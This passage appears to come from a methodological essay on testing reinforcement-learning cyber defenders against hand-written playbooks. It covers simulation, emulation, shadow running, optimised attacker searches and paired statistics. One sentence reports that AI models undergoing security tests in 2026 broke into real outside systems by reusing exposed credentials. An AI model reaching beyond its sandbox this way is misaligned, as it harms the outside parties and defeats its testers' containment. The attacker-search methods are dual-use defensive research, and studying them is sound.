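When no episodes match, the ordinary estimate is zero. In the CAGE challenges, zero is a perfect score, so a tester who didn't check the weights could conclude that the playbook was flawless.

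Logs from another deterministic playbook don't help evaluate the tested playbook. The two have the same score if they always choose the same response, and when they disagree, the logs don't record what would happen after the tested playbook's response. The same problem arises for a learned defender that always picks its most probable action.

One remedy is to have the old defender occasionally choose at random. In Challenge 2, it could pick evenly among the 145 actions 10% of the time. A playbook response that it would otherwise never choose would then have a probability of about 0.0007, so one disagreement would multiply the weight by 1,450. Random actions do no harm in a simulator, but there the tester could run the playbook directly. On a live network, random actions could disrupt the organisation's work.

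Off-policy evaluation can therefore bias a comparison without anyone intending it. Logs from one learned defender may give a usable estimate for a similar learned defender but none for the playbook. That difference comes from whose logs the tester used and isn't evidence about either defender's robustness.

### Running the attacker again

If the tester has the attacker's code, it's usually better to run it against each defender than to replay the actions it took against a different defender. The attacker can then react to the isolation at step 3, and the average score over many episodes estimates J(d, a) directly.

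In the dataset that Masukawa and colleagues released with *Trident*, runs of the same attack script differ so widely from seed to seed that a single recording reveals little about the attacker. The team recorded 13,744 trajectories, 10,000 from CAGE Challenge 4 and 3,744 from Cyberwheel, by running scripted attackers against a fixed learned defender in each simulator. With machine names, addresses and step numbers removed, the 9,500 Challenge 4 training trajectories still contained 8,546 different sequences of action types.

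The dataset was built to train attackers, and its logs would be a poor basis for scoring a new defender. The action types that Masukawa and colleagues list all belong to the attacker. The Challenge 4 records have no reward field, and the data description mentions no probabilities for the defender's actions. But each record includes the attacker's source code, so a tester can rerun that attacker against a different defender with new seeds. The researchers' test servers are designed to run attack code against working defenders.

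Analysts can't rerun a human intruder's attack against a different defence, and the log doesn't show how the intruder would have responded to one. An analyst who writes a script based on the incident has to guess, and can make the guess visible by writing several versions. For example, the attacker could leave after losing the workstation in one version and switch to a second foothold in another. If the playbook beats the learned defender against only one version, the comparison depends on the guess behind that version.

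### Emulated networks and real attack tools

Rerunning an attacker in a simulator gives a valid answer for a simplified network. An emulated network tests more of the system because the defender must read alerts from real software and issue commands that real machines carry out. Du and Kiekintveld, for example, tested FOE-Dreamer on an emulated network of eight machines.

Adversary emulation tools provide the attacks. Many organise their techniques by MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' goals and methods. Cyberwheel bases its attacks on Atomic Red Team, a collection of small tests for ATT&CK techniques. The emulator in CybORG runs exploits through Metasploit, a widely used penetration-testing framework. *CyGIL* (2021) describes an emulated training network where learning agents can use such tools.

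These tools let a tester repeat the same technique against every defender, but they don't necessarily adapt when a defender interferes. A fixed list of commands that keeps running after the attacker has lost its foothold has much the same weakness as a recording, so the attacker also needs logic for choosing its next action.

Emulated networks have to be sealed off, especially when an AI system plays the attacker. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in summer 2026, AI models built by Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real outside systems while undergoing security tests. Most did so by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

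### How well simulated training transfers

The original CybORG paper reported that attacking agents succeeded in 66% of runs when moved from simulation to emulation, with no defender opposing them. Standen and colleagues trained 21 agents to take full control of a Windows server on a network of three machines, including the attacker's own. All 21 succeeded in simulation. The researchers then ran each agent ten times on virtual machines, and 139 of the 210 runs succeeded.

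Almost half of the agents succeeded on every run, and four failed all ten. If every agent had the same 66% chance of success on each run, the chance of a particular agent failing all ten would be about one in 50,000. Some training runs had evidently produced policies that worked only in the simulator. One agent failed because it never took the action needed to route its attack around a firewall. It probably didn't take that action because it had learned to rely on a detail of the simulated observations that was missing from the emulator.

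A defender could rely on a simulator's quirks in the same way, but the 66% doesn't predict how often that would happen. *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023) also cautions that the network was small and that about a third of the transfers failed. *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023) reports that CybORG's emulator was closed source, so other researchers would have had trouble repeating the test.

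One response is to build the simulator from the emulator's data. *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Li, El Rami and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of CyGIL that does this automatically. Agents use the same actions and observations in both environments. *Enabling A Network AI Gym for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2023) reports that agents trained in the generated simulator can be trained further or tested in the emulator. The published tests are preliminary, and *Towards Autonomous Cyber Operation Agents* (2023) concentrates on attackers.

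A simulator built from recorded data also can't reliably represent attacks that were never recorded. If the emulator never ran a stealthy exploit, for example, the data can't show which alerts that exploit would cause. The tester would have to run new attacks in the emulator first.

When a test moves from a simulator to an emulated network and also changes the attacker, either change could affect the results. Separating the two effects requires testing each defender against the old and new attackers in both environments, which makes four sets of runs. The playbook needs all four too, because its rules may also depend on how the simulator reports alerts.

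### An industrial defender tested in emulation

*Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, September 2026) reports an experiment that shows how much emulation can add and how much it can leave untested. Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical processes. The defender in the experiment protects two emulated water tanks, the two controllers that run them and three supervisory machines, all running in software containers with simulated staff activity in the background.

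Every 30 seconds, the defender receives six counts of network packets. It can do nothing, reset one supervisory machine, reset one tank process or reset everything. A reset changes the target's address and login credentials, which shuts the attacker out but can briefly interrupt operations. The defender loses 10 points for each period in which a tank is corrupted, smaller amounts as an attacker advances through the supervisory machines, and 2 or 3 points for each component it resets.

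Le and Stadler ran the emulated network for 40,000 periods, or about 14 days, to learn how attacks affect the packet counts. Fully modeling how traffic depends on the state of the system and the defender's action would have needed about 100 million measurements, so they simplified the model to make traffic depend only on the attacker's current action. They then trained the defenders in a simulator that uses this model. Each training run covered five million periods, which took about an hour in the simulator and would have taken almost five years in the emulator.

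The best defender, BF-PPO, keeps 500 guesses about the state of the system and updates them as new counts arrive. Le and Stadler tested it in the emulator for 20 episodes against each of three attackers. One heads for the tanks by the shortest route, another explores the supervisory machines first, and the third adapts by avoiding components the defender has just reset. BF-PPO performed almost as well as a defender that could see the system's true state. Its results in emulation differed from those in simulation, which Le and Stadler attribute to the simulator being only an approximation.

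The experiment also included a rule that uses unusually detailed information. At each step, it uses estimated probabilities of how far the attacker has got to calculate the expected penalty for leaving each component alone, then resets the component with the highest penalty if that penalty exceeds a threshold. BF-PPO consistently beat this rule in simulation, though Le and Stadler set the thresholds from the penalty for a reset instead of tuning them. They report emulator results only for the learned defenders, so the experiment doesn't show whether BF-PPO's advantage over a rule holds on real software.

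It doesn't test robustness to a changed attacker either, because the same three attackers appeared in training and testing. Le and Stadler varied the ports, probe types and amounts of data the attackers used, but not their strategies. They say they did not study whether the model generalises to other attacks or system configurations. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* that BF-PPO's guesses, like other belief updates, depend on a model of how the attacker behaves, which is a reason for concern if the attacker changes.

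A held-out test would be feasible. Running one defender against one attacker for 20 episodes takes about 17 hours, so testing three new attackers would take about two days for BF-PPO and another two for the rule. But with only 20 episodes per attacker, the test could easily miss a rare, severe failure. If a defender fails this way in 5% of episodes, there is a 36% chance that 20 episodes will include no such failure.

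Le and Stadler plan to move to an industrial test bed and add safety constraints, which limit what a defender may do to a running process.

### Shadow running on a live network

In shadow running, a frozen defender receives alerts from a live network and chooses responses, but nobody carries them out. The organisation's existing playbook and analysts stay in control. Shadow running exposes the defender to real users, missing data and software that no test network included, without letting it cause an outage.

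Shadow running is particularly good at finding false alarms. A defender that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day. If it wrongly ordered a reset in just 0.1% of quiet periods, it would order almost three unnecessary resets a day, which a short trial would reveal. But 30 days without an unnecessary reset would not rule out rarer errors. If such errors occur independently at a steady rate, the true rate could still be as high as one every ten days, at 95% confidence.

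Shadow running has the same limit as replay, because the defender's orders aren't carried out. If it orders a machine's isolation, the next alerts come from a network where the machine is still connected. A defender that repeats the order ten times may have made only one mistake, so the tester should count incidents as well as orders. The organisation also can't conclude that a response would have stopped an attack if it was never carried out.

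Real attacks may be too rare to test anything in a short trial. The organisation can stage some with an adversary emulation tool if it has permission and limits the possible damage. If the staged attacks use techniques absent from training, the organisation can compare how soon the learned defender and the playbook react amid real traffic. It still can't compare what happens after their first responses.

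### The NCSC's advice on agentic defence

The next step after shadow running is to let the defender act. The NCSC's published advice on AI agents is relevant here, though it covers agents in general, not just defenders trained by reinforcement learning.

NCSC's September 2026 blog post *One does not simply defend agentically* argues that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers but can still do much to benefit from it. An attacker's problems are mostly technical, such as finding an exploit or avoiding detection. Dave Chismon, who wrote the post and is the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, quotes a maxim that a defender's problems are "political". A response that works in an emulator may still be unacceptable if it takes a hospital system offline without approval.

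The agency's wider advice is cautious. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agency calls for sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls. According to an NCSC summary reprinted by New Business, joint guidance from the NCSC and international partners tells organisations to start small, use agents only for low-risk tasks and apply established security controls from the outset. Yet the agency also has ambitious plans for automated defence. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* describes a proposed national system of attacking and defending agents, which would require reliable, explainable AI and leave each organisation in control of its own agents.

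A learned defender could start by increasing logging on its own, while an analyst approves every isolation or reset. Access controls should enforce that limit, so that an unfamiliar attacker can't trick the defender into shutting down a critical server. For a fair comparison, the playbook should have the same permissions and the same analyst.

| Test bed | Claims it can support | Claims it can't support |
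|---|---|---|
| Replayed recordings | Whether and when a defender reacts, its first response, and false alarms in quiet periods | What happens after its responses change the attack |
| Off-policy evaluation | A score against the recorded attacker, if the log has action probabilities and good coverage | Scores for most deterministic playbooks, or against attackers missing from the logs |
| Simulation with the attacker rerun | Level, change and regret against named attackers under the simulator's rules | Performance on real software |
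| Emulated network | Whether responses work on real software against named attackers | Effects on real users, or the frequency of rare failures when there are few episodes |
| Shadow running | False alarms, delays and data faults on the organisation's own network | Whether the responses would stop an attacker |
| Shadow running with staged attacks | Detection and first response to chosen techniques amid real traffic | The rest of the attack after an effective response |
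| Live control of low-risk actions | The effects of those actions on users and on the incidents that occur | The effects of actions the defender may not take, or its response to attackers that never appear |

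## Testing with attackers designed to beat the defender

A defender can do well against a held-out script because the script happens to miss the defender's weaknesses. An optimised attacker is a harder test because the tester trains it or searches for it to do as much damage as possible to a particular defender. *The Art of Digital Deception* (Meijer, 2024) reports an early test of this kind in CybORG, against a fixed learned defender that coped well with the simulator's scripted attackers. Meijer's attacker could influence the defender only by acting on the network, yet it reduced the defender's ability to protect the operational server by more than 40%.

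### How the search works

The tester first freezes the whole defender, including any filter or rule for switching between policies. From the attacker's side, the defender then becomes part of the environment. In simplified notation,

P(next state | state, a) = Σᵤ d(u | h) × P(next state | state, u, a)

where a is the attacker's action, u runs over the defender's possible responses, and d(u | h) is the probability that the defender chooses u after the history h. The attacker now faces an ordinary single-player learning problem. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) used this simplification to test Solly, a program that plays Liar's Poker. A small neural network was enough for the opponents that trained against frozen copies of Solly.

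A tester can look for the best response, or most damaging attacker, with reinforcement learning, by automatically tuning a script's settings, or by having a language model write new scripts. Whatever the method, the test has the same steps:

1. Decide what the attacker may do and observe, and how many simulator steps the search may use.
2. Run the search several times with different training seeds, preferably using more than one method.
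3. Score every attacker the search produces, together with the existing scripted attackers, on the same environment seeds.
4. Keep the attacker that does the most damage, run it again on new seeds and report the second score.

Step 3 includes the scripts because a trained attacker can be weaker than the script it was meant to improve on. Step 4 includes a second run because the most damaging of several noisy results is partly due to luck.

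The report should also give the number of runs, each run's result and the computing power used. In their Challenge 2 experiment, Potteiger and colleagues trained each attacker four times, for 1.25 million simulator steps per run, and kept the version that disrupted the operational server most often. Simulator steps alone can mislead, because a search that uses a pretrained language model starts with knowledge that a search from scratch has to acquire.

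### Why a failed search proves little

Suppose the search finds an attacker â. The true best response does at least as much damage, so

min over a of J(d, a) ≤ J(d, â)

The defender's worst-case loss is at least the loss the search found, and it may be much larger. Exploitability is the difference between this worst-case loss and the smallest worst-case loss any defender could achieve. Nobody has calculated that minimum for the CAGE networks, but it is the same for every defender in the same game, so a tester who knew two defenders' worst-case losses could rank them without it.

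A search for damaging attackers gives only a lower limit on each defender's worst-case loss. If it finds an attacker that makes one defender lose 500 points and another lose 800, the second defender's worst-case loss is at least 800. The first's could be 500 or 5,000, so the result doesn't establish which defender is more robust in the worst case.

Restarts help, but a few of them can still miss a serious weakness. If each run has a 20% chance of finding one, four runs have a 59% chance of finding it at least once, and it takes 14 runs to pass 95%. If four runs all fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on each run's chance of success is still 53%. This assumes the search method can find the weakness at all.

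A stronger search for attackers can also change which defender looks better. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) tested programs that play the board game Diplomacy against several kinds of opponent built to exploit them. Two of the trained programs were less exploitable than an earlier program that had learned from example games when the opponent was based on only a few samples of a program's play. The ranking was much less clear when each program faced the best opponents found for it.

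A tester can check the search for attackers by running it on a problem with a known answer. Timbers and colleagues did this with games small enough for an exact calculation, and the estimates from their learned opponents converged to the true exploitability. For a network, the tester could use a version with three machines, or plant a flaw in a defender and see whether the search finds it. If the search misses the planted flaw, finding nothing in the real defender is unlikely to provide much reassurance.

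### The CAGE Challenge 2 winner and KEEP

Potteiger and colleagues ran their search against two learned defenders, KEEP and Cardiff University's winning entry in Challenge 2. Neither defender allowed BLine or Meander to disrupt the operational server in 1,000 test episodes.

The researchers trained attackers with two kinds of reward. One came from the simulator and mostly gave the attacker credit for the points the defender lost. The other gave it credit for progress through the stages of an intrusion, ending with repeated disruption of the operational server. The table shows the percentage of time steps on which each attacker disrupted that server.

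| Actions added for the attacker | Winner, simulator's reward | Winner, staged reward | KEEP, simulator's reward | KEEP, staged reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Flooding | 4% | 61% | 0% | 43% |
| Stealthy exploit | 7% | 72% | 14% | 71% |
| Both | 24% | 67% | 15% | 63% |

The top row is the clearest evidence that scripted attackers can hide a weakness. Limited to the same actions as BLine and Meander, the learned attacker disrupted the server on 66% of steps against the winner. The defender loses ten points for each disruption, so the winner lost at least 660 points over 100 steps, more than half of what a defender that does nothing loses to BLine.

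The attacker optimised for the simulator's reward managed only 3% against the same defender. A tester who used only that reward would have reported that the winner withstood an optimised attacker. The same would have happened with KEEP and flooding, where one search found no disruption and the other found 43%.

KEEP's zero in the top row deserves the same caution, because KEEP may be more robust than the winner against the original actions, or the search may have missed an attack that disrupts the server. Four training runs with the staged reward failed to disrupt it, although the attacker they produced still lowered KEEP's score to −42.1.

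The table also contains evidence that the search did not always find the best attacker. An attacker with both new actions can ignore flooding and use only the stealthy exploit, so the best attacker with both must disrupt the server at least as often as the best attacker with the exploit alone. Yet against KEEP, the attackers found by the search had disruption rates of 63% with both actions and 71% with the exploit alone. The staged reward encouraged the attacker to flood at least three machines before moving on, which probably led it away from the most disruptive strategy. The combined attack was still more damaging by total score.

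The Cardiff entry's hand-written switching rule could choose the wrong policy against a learned attacker that resembles neither BLine nor Meander. Potteiger and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the two defenders also differ in how they represent the network.

### What retraining against the new attacker achieved

Potteiger and colleagues then retrained KEEP on a mixture of the learned attacker, BLine and Meander. They left out the Cardiff entry because its switching rule didn't fit their training method. Percentages in brackets show how often the attacker disrupted the operational server.

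| Actions added for the attacker | Frozen KEEP, learned attacker | Retrained KEEP, learned attacker | Retrained KEEP, BLine | Retrained KEEP, Meander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −42.1 (0%) | −35.9 (0%) | −17.8 | −21.1 |
| Flooding | −392.4 (43%) | −21.3 (0%) | −19.1 | −21.5 |
| Stealthy exploit | −757.5 (71%) | −55.2 (8%) | −24.9 | −21.7 |
| Both | −894.1 (63%) | −39.7 (0%) | −21.2 | −18.8 |

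The retrained versions lost at most ten more points to either BLine or Meander than the frozen KEEP did. That loss is small where the new attacker had been doing hundreds of points of damage. But without new actions, the 7.2 points lost across the two old attackers outweigh the 6.2 gained against the learned one.

The scores after retraining don't show that KEEP became robust to optimised attackers, because they don't include a new search for attackers that beat the retrained versions. That search would need at least as large a budget as the first. If it found another devastating attacker, retraining would have replaced one weakness with another.

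Retraining doesn't always work so well. The gains were small when Rice and colleagues continued training KEEP against Wrecker in Challenge 4. The two experiments used different networks, attackers and training procedures, so we can't tell which of these caused the difference in results.

### Trident's attacks on five defenders

Masukawa and colleagues built Trident, which uses language models to search for attackers. One model reads a summary of earlier attack logs and proposes a strategy, and another turns the strategy into a program. Trident runs the program against the frozen defender in a simulator and uses the result to train the first model. In Challenge 4, the programs change the stock attacker's preferences for machines and actions and how it processes observations. The rest of the attacker's logic stays the same, so the search covers only a small part of what an attacker could do.

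The researchers trained a separate attacker for each defender. They also trained PPO attackers, which chose one action at a time, for 4 million simulator steps per defender, compared with 1.2 million for Trident. All the Challenge 4 defenders were learned, although H-MARL Expert uses an expert-written rule to coordinate its learned parts.

| Defender | Stock attacker | PPO attacker | Trident attacker | Increase in loss, stock to Trident |
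|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP's architecture, retrained | −202.34 | −311.11 | −2083.68 | 930% |
| H-MARL Expert | −132.63 | −271.88 | −849.85 | 541% |
| A second H-MARL defender | −940.87 | −314.52 | −2241.72 | 138% |
| MARL | −171.09 | −262.13 | −1716.73 | 903% |

Trident found far more damaging attackers than PPO did, with less than a third of the simulator steps, though it also had the advantage of three pretrained language models. PPO's attacker against the second H-MARL defender was much weaker than the stock attacker, so on that result alone the defender would seem to do better against an attacker trained to beat it.

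PPO's poor results could partly reflect how it was connected to the simulator. Rice and colleagues point out that the simulator drops orders sent to busy attackers as well as to busy defenders. It is unknown whether this affected the PPO attacker, but a tester should rule out this sort of fault before treating a failed search as evidence that the defender is robust.

On Cyberwheel, PPO did better than Trident, the reverse of their order in Challenge 4. The Cyberwheel defender earns positive points, mainly by luring the attacker to decoys, and scored 4574.59 against the stock attacker. Trident reduced this to 35.70 and PPO to −66.35. A tester who had picked Trident for its Challenge 4 results would have used the slightly weaker method on Cyberwheel.

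The scores in the table are averages over three runs, which suit judging a search method, but the strongest attacker found is more informative for judging a defender. In another experiment, Masukawa and colleagues switched off a step in which Trident repairs faulty programs. Three training runs against H-MARL Expert produced scores of −646.04, −741.14 and −1358.14. The researchers treat the last as an outlier, but it shows that H-MARL Expert's worst-case loss is at least 1,358 points an episode, not 850.

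Trident's attackers earned rewards for reaching milestones, such as gaining root access, rather than for lowering the defender's score. In Challenge 4, the attackers' rewards and the defender's score were strongly negatively correlated (−0.87 to −0.94). On Cyberwheel, attackers trained without a penalty for hitting decoys learned to attack them repeatedly, which raised both sides' rewards. Plotting the attacker's reward against the defender's score during training would reveal this kind of mistake.

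### Why the percentages mislead

Masukawa and colleagues report an average degradation of 628% for Challenge 4. This is the mean of the four percentages in the table, each of which is a defender's extra loss divided by its loss to the stock attacker. The percentage can therefore be very large for a defender that lost little to the stock attacker.

The second H-MARL defender has by far the smallest percentage increase in losses, but it lost more points to Trident than any other defender. Adding up all four defenders' losses before calculating the percentage gives an increase of 376% instead of 628%.

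The effect would be even larger in a comparison with a playbook. Suppose a playbook loses 1,400 points to the stock attacker and 2,100 to an attacker optimised against it. Its loss grows by 50%, compared with 930% for the defender with KEEP's architecture. Yet the two lose almost the same number of points to attackers optimised against them, and the learned defender loses far fewer to the stock attacker.

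A defender that does nothing loses 6592.68 points to the stock attacker. As a share of that loss, the retrained KEEP's loss rose from 3% to 32%, and H-MARL Expert's rose from 2% to 13%.

Both defenders became much less effective against Trident's attackers. Nobody has published how much damage these attackers do to an undefended network, but if it is at least as much as the stock attacker does, the two defenders still prevented at least 68% and 87% of the damage.

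### Defenders' scores against Wrecker

Rice and colleagues wrote Wrecker without a search, using the same kinds of adjustment that Trident's programs can make. H-MARL Expert scored −842.76 against Wrecker, almost the same as its average of −849.85 against attackers that Trident had trained to beat H-MARL Expert. Either Wrecker was a lucky choice, or an average Trident run finds an attacker much weaker than the worst one possible for H-MARL Expert. The single run in which H-MARL Expert scored −1358.14 suggests the second explanation.

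KEEP scored −1115.65 against Wrecker and −2083.68 against Trident, but these scores are harder to compare because Rice and colleagues ran the released policy, while Masukawa and colleagues retrained theirs.

Rice and colleagues also ran several rule defenders against Wrecker. All except the rule that sees the true state of the network ran only with a supervisor, the same Restore-ordering rule that they added to KEEP. Here, the supervisor leaves at least 32 steps between orders to the same agent, and in the results below it waits until the agent is free.

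| Defender | Stock attacker | Wrecker |
|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −187.32 | −1115.65 |
| H-MARL Expert | −136.43 | −842.76 |
| KEEP with supervisor | −174.83 | −490.72 |
| H-MARL Expert with supervisor | −133.09 | −427.96 |
| Alert-counting rule with supervisor | not published | −372.64 |
| Alert-counting rule with a decoy on each server, with supervisor | not published | −380.56 |
| Alert-counting rule with up to three decoys per machine, with supervisor | not published | −413.37 |
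| Rule that sees the true state, no supervisor | not published | −274.88 |

With the same supervisor, the plain alert-counting rule lost 118 fewer points to Wrecker than KEEP did and 55 fewer than H-MARL Expert did. Of these results, this one comes closest to showing that a simple playbook can compete with the learned defenders when the attacker changes.

The evidence is weak because the supervisor affects the scores so much. It raised KEEP's score by 625 points, and it may add more for a defender that leaves it more to do. The ranking also reverses when the supervisor sends orders without waiting. KEEP then scores −663.38 and the plain rule −949.63, partly because the rule's own orders also get lost when its agents are busy. The same team wrote Wrecker and the rules, so it may have had some familiarity with Wrecker when it wrote the rules.

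Without scores against the stock attacker, nobody can calculate how much each rule's score changed when Wrecker replaced that attacker. Running the alert-counting rule against both attackers, with no supervisor, would fill the most important gap in the table.

### Optimising an attacker against a playbook

Potteiger et al. and Masukawa et al. searched for attackers that could beat defenders whose responses were wholly or mostly learned. Their results show that learned defenders have serious weaknesses, but they can't show that playbooks are sturdier, because neither team ran the same search against a hand-written playbook.

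A search may well succeed against a playbook, because many playbooks always respond to the same alerts in the same way, so an attacker can learn exactly which behaviour triggers a response. For example, a rule that waits for a second alert gives the attacker a predictable amount of time after the first. The Sigma evasions that Uetz and colleagues found also suggest that written triggers can be easy to evade, even without machine learning.

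On the other hand, a playbook may have fewer strange weaknesses. A neural network can respond badly to a combination of alerts that never appeared in training, while a rule such as "restore any server with a confirmed malicious file" still applies to an unfamiliar attack. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger. A fair test is practical because simulating a playbook usually takes less computing power than running a neural network, so searching for attacks that beat the playbook should take no more computing power than the same search against the network.

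The tester should search for one attacker that beats the learned defender and another that beats the playbook, giving both searches the same attacker actions, number of steps, number of restarts and choice of methods. Each search may need its own training settings, so the tester should spend equal effort tuning each one. If the first attacker can see the learned defender's parameters, the second should be able to read the playbook. The tester should then run each attacker against both defenders to see whether it found a weakness in one defender or is a strong attacker in general.

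### Treating the test as a game

A tester with several defenders and attackers can put the expected score for every pairing in a table. The table is a small game in which one side picks a row and the other picks a column. Empirical game-theoretic analysis is the study of games built from simulated results, and *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) draws on this literature.

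The cross-test by McFadden and colleagues on MiniCAGE is large enough to serve as an example. The last row, calculated from their scores, shows a defender that picks one of the two policies at random before each episode.

| Defender | Against BLine | Against Meander | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on BLine | −19.0 | −104.1 | −104.1 |
| Policy trained on Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 | −79.0 |
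| BLine policy 17% of the time, Meander policy 83% | −68.5 | −68.5 | −68.5 |

An attacker that knows which policy it faces can choose the script that does more damage. Both scripts do the same damage against the random mixture, so knowing the mixture doesn't help the attacker. The mixture guarantees a score of −68.5, which is better than either policy alone or any other mixture of the two can guarantee. Within this small game, the policy trained on Meander is exploitable by 10.5 points and the policy trained on BLine by 35.6. The uncertainty in the original scores is larger than some of these differences, so the exact proportions of the mixture aren't reliable.

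The table could also include a playbook. Suppose it lost 70 points to each script. It would do far worse than the specialised policy against BLine and worse than the other policy against Meander, but its worst score would be better than either policy's worst score. An operator who expects attackers to adapt could reasonably prefer the playbook.

The table's main limitation is that it contains only the strategies somebody thought to include. The double oracle method is one standard remedy. The tester calculates the best mixture of strategies for each side, then trains a new attacker against the defenders' mixture and a new defender against the attackers' mixture. The tester adds both to the table and repeats the process until neither side can find an improvement. For a playbook, the tester asks its author to revise the rules instead of training a new defender. The result is only as good as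 the searches for new strategies, because a weak search for new attackers will stop the process too early.

*Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* applies game theory to the much simpler decision of when to act. The attacker chooses when to start an intrusion and when to stop it. The defender has a fixed list of responses, from the least disruptive to blocking all outside access, and chooses when to use the next one. Hammar and Stadler assume that the attacker sees everything the defender sees and also knows the true state.

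Hammar and Stadler prove that the best strategies in this game have thresholds. The defender should use its next response once the probability of an intrusion is high enough, and the threshold depends on how many responses it has left. A playbook could include this rule, with one threshold for each response. A learned defender and a well-written playbook could therefore behave identically on this problem, and learning would be a way to find the right thresholds.

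The proof covers only an attacker that adapts when it starts and stops but follows a fixed script during the intrusion. If the attacker changed its methods partway through, the thresholds might no longer be the best ones.

### When attackers can't practise on the defender

A common objection to these tests is that real intruders can't attack a defender thousands of times before the attempt that counts. Each run by Potteiger and colleagues used 12,500 episodes, and Trident used 2,400 per defender. On a live network, a few failed intrusions could alert the organisation, which would then investigate and change its defences.

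The damage done by an optimised attacker shows what could happen in a very bad case and isn't a forecast of the average attack. But this doesn't mean that attackers need thousands of attempts on the live network to find a serious weakness.

Attackers may be able to practise against a learned defender outside the network it protects. The code and trained policies for KEEP and H-MARL Expert are public, so anyone can run them in a simulator as often as they like. A criminal group could also buy a commercial defender and attack its own copy. Playbooks carry a similar risk when organisations share them or rely on public detection rules.

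Second, attackers can find some weaknesses without training against the defender. Wrecker damaged KEEP and H-MARL Expert without any tuning against them. Before any training against a defender, Trident's starting model wrote attackers that did 65% as much extra damage to H-MARL Expert as the fully trained version's attackers did, and 58% as much to the second H-MARL defender. The figures were only 16% for KEEP's architecture and 17% for MARL, so training mattered much more against those two. These percentages, calculated from the scores Masukawa and colleagues report, somewhat overstate the untrained model's performance because its scores leave out programs that failed to run.

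A tester can address the objection by reporting the damage attackers cause after different amounts of practice against the defender, such as 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 episodes. An organisation that keeps its defender private might give most weight to the results at 0 and 10 episodes, while one that uses a published policy should look at the result at 1,000. Running the same test on the playbook would show whether its weaknesses are easier or harder to find than the learned defender's, which a single score at the end of a long search can't show.

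Another useful test is to train the attacker on a stand-in, such as a second defender with the same design but a different training seed, then run that attacker once against the real defender. Neither Potteiger and colleagues nor Masukawa and colleagues report how an attacker scores against a defender it wasn't trained to beat. If attackers trained on a stand-in do well against the real defender, keeping a learned policy secret offers little protection. The corresponding test for playbooks would train the attacker on rules that a different author wrote for the same network.

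## Scoring the comparison and separating it from noise

After both frozen defenders have faced the old attacker and the new one, the tester has four average scores. The claim that one defender is more robust than the other depends on a single quantity calculated from all four, the difference in changes:

D = [J(learned, new) − J(learned, old)] − [J(playbook, new) − J(playbook, old)]

The first bracket is the change in the learned defender's score, and the second is the change in the playbook's. A negative D means the new attacker hurt the learned defender more than the playbook. D is also the change in the learned defender's lead over the playbook. In the invented example with attackers A, B and C, replacing A with B gives D = −40 − 10 = −50, and the learned defender's lead shrinks from 60 points to 10.

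The learned defender was still ahead, so the tester should report the four scores alongside D. The tester should also choose the scale in advance, because the sign of D can depend on it. When RandomMeander replaced Meander in Wolk and colleagues' experiment, D for Ensemble against Heuristic Restore was −23.9 points, which favours Heuristic Restore. When calculated from the share of the do-nothing loss that each defender prevented, D was +1.0 percentage points, which favours Ensemble. The share seems to me the better scale for judging how well a defender copes with attackers of different strengths, but an operator who bears the losses may care more about points.

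### One test instead of two

Whether a new attacker hurts one defender more than the other depends on the difference between their drops in score. Testers often test each drop separately instead, which can make it look as if the attacker hurt only one defender. Suppose the learned defender's score fell by 20 points, with a 95% interval from 4 to 36, and the playbook's fell by 12, with an interval from −4 to 28. Only the first drop is statistically significant, but the two differ by just 8 points. If the estimates are independent, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −15 to 31, so the new attacker may have lowered the playbook's score more.

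Bland and Altman (2011), in *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used*, measured how often testing each group separately against its own baseline misleads. They simulated 10,000 medical trials in which two treatments had the same effect. In 37.1% of the trials, one group's improvement was significant and the other's was not. If each test has a probability P of detecting the change, the probability that only one of them detects it is 2P(1 − P), which reaches 50% when P is one half. A valid test at the usual threshold would find a false difference only 5% of the time.

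The shortcut also favours noisy defenders, because a test is less likely to detect a change when a defender's scores vary more. An erratic playbook could therefore pass as a stable one. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, recommend running one test on the difference between the two effects. Here that means checking whether the interval for D excludes zero.

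### A paired bootstrap

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the results the tester already has. For D, it works as follows:

1. Choose n environment seeds. On each seed, run four episodes, one for each pairing of defender and attacker.
2. Calculate D separately for each seed from its four scores.
3. Average the n values to estimate D.
4. Draw n seeds at random from the original n, allowing repeats, and average their values of D. Do this 10,000 times.
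5. Sort the 10,000 averages and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

Rice and colleagues use 10,000 resamples in this way for their paired comparisons, and they also count the episodes each side wins. The two measures can disagree when a few large gains raise the average, as happened when a supervising rule was added to KEEP. Its average against the stock attacker rose by 12.5 points, with an interval from 0.1 to 25.7, but the supervised version did better in only 57 of 100 episodes, with two ties, which chance could easily produce.

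Bootstrap resamples can't include a collapse that didn't occur in the test. If a defender collapses in one episode in 500 and the tester runs 100 episodes, the sample will probably contain no collapse, in which case none of the 10,000 resamples will either.

Using the same environment seeds for every pairing removes the luck of one defender drawing easier networks than the other. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the size of the benefit for a comparison of two systems, X and Y:

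variance with pairing = variance without pairing − (2/n) × covariance of X's and Y's scores

Pairing helps when a seed that is hard for one system is also hard for the other. It makes no difference when their scores are unrelated, and it makes the estimate less precise when seeds that are easy for one system are hard for the other. In Sharma's test, which compared two tax policies in a simulated economy on 22 seeds, the correlations between the two policies' scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. For one measure, income per person, pairing made the interval about a tenth as wide.

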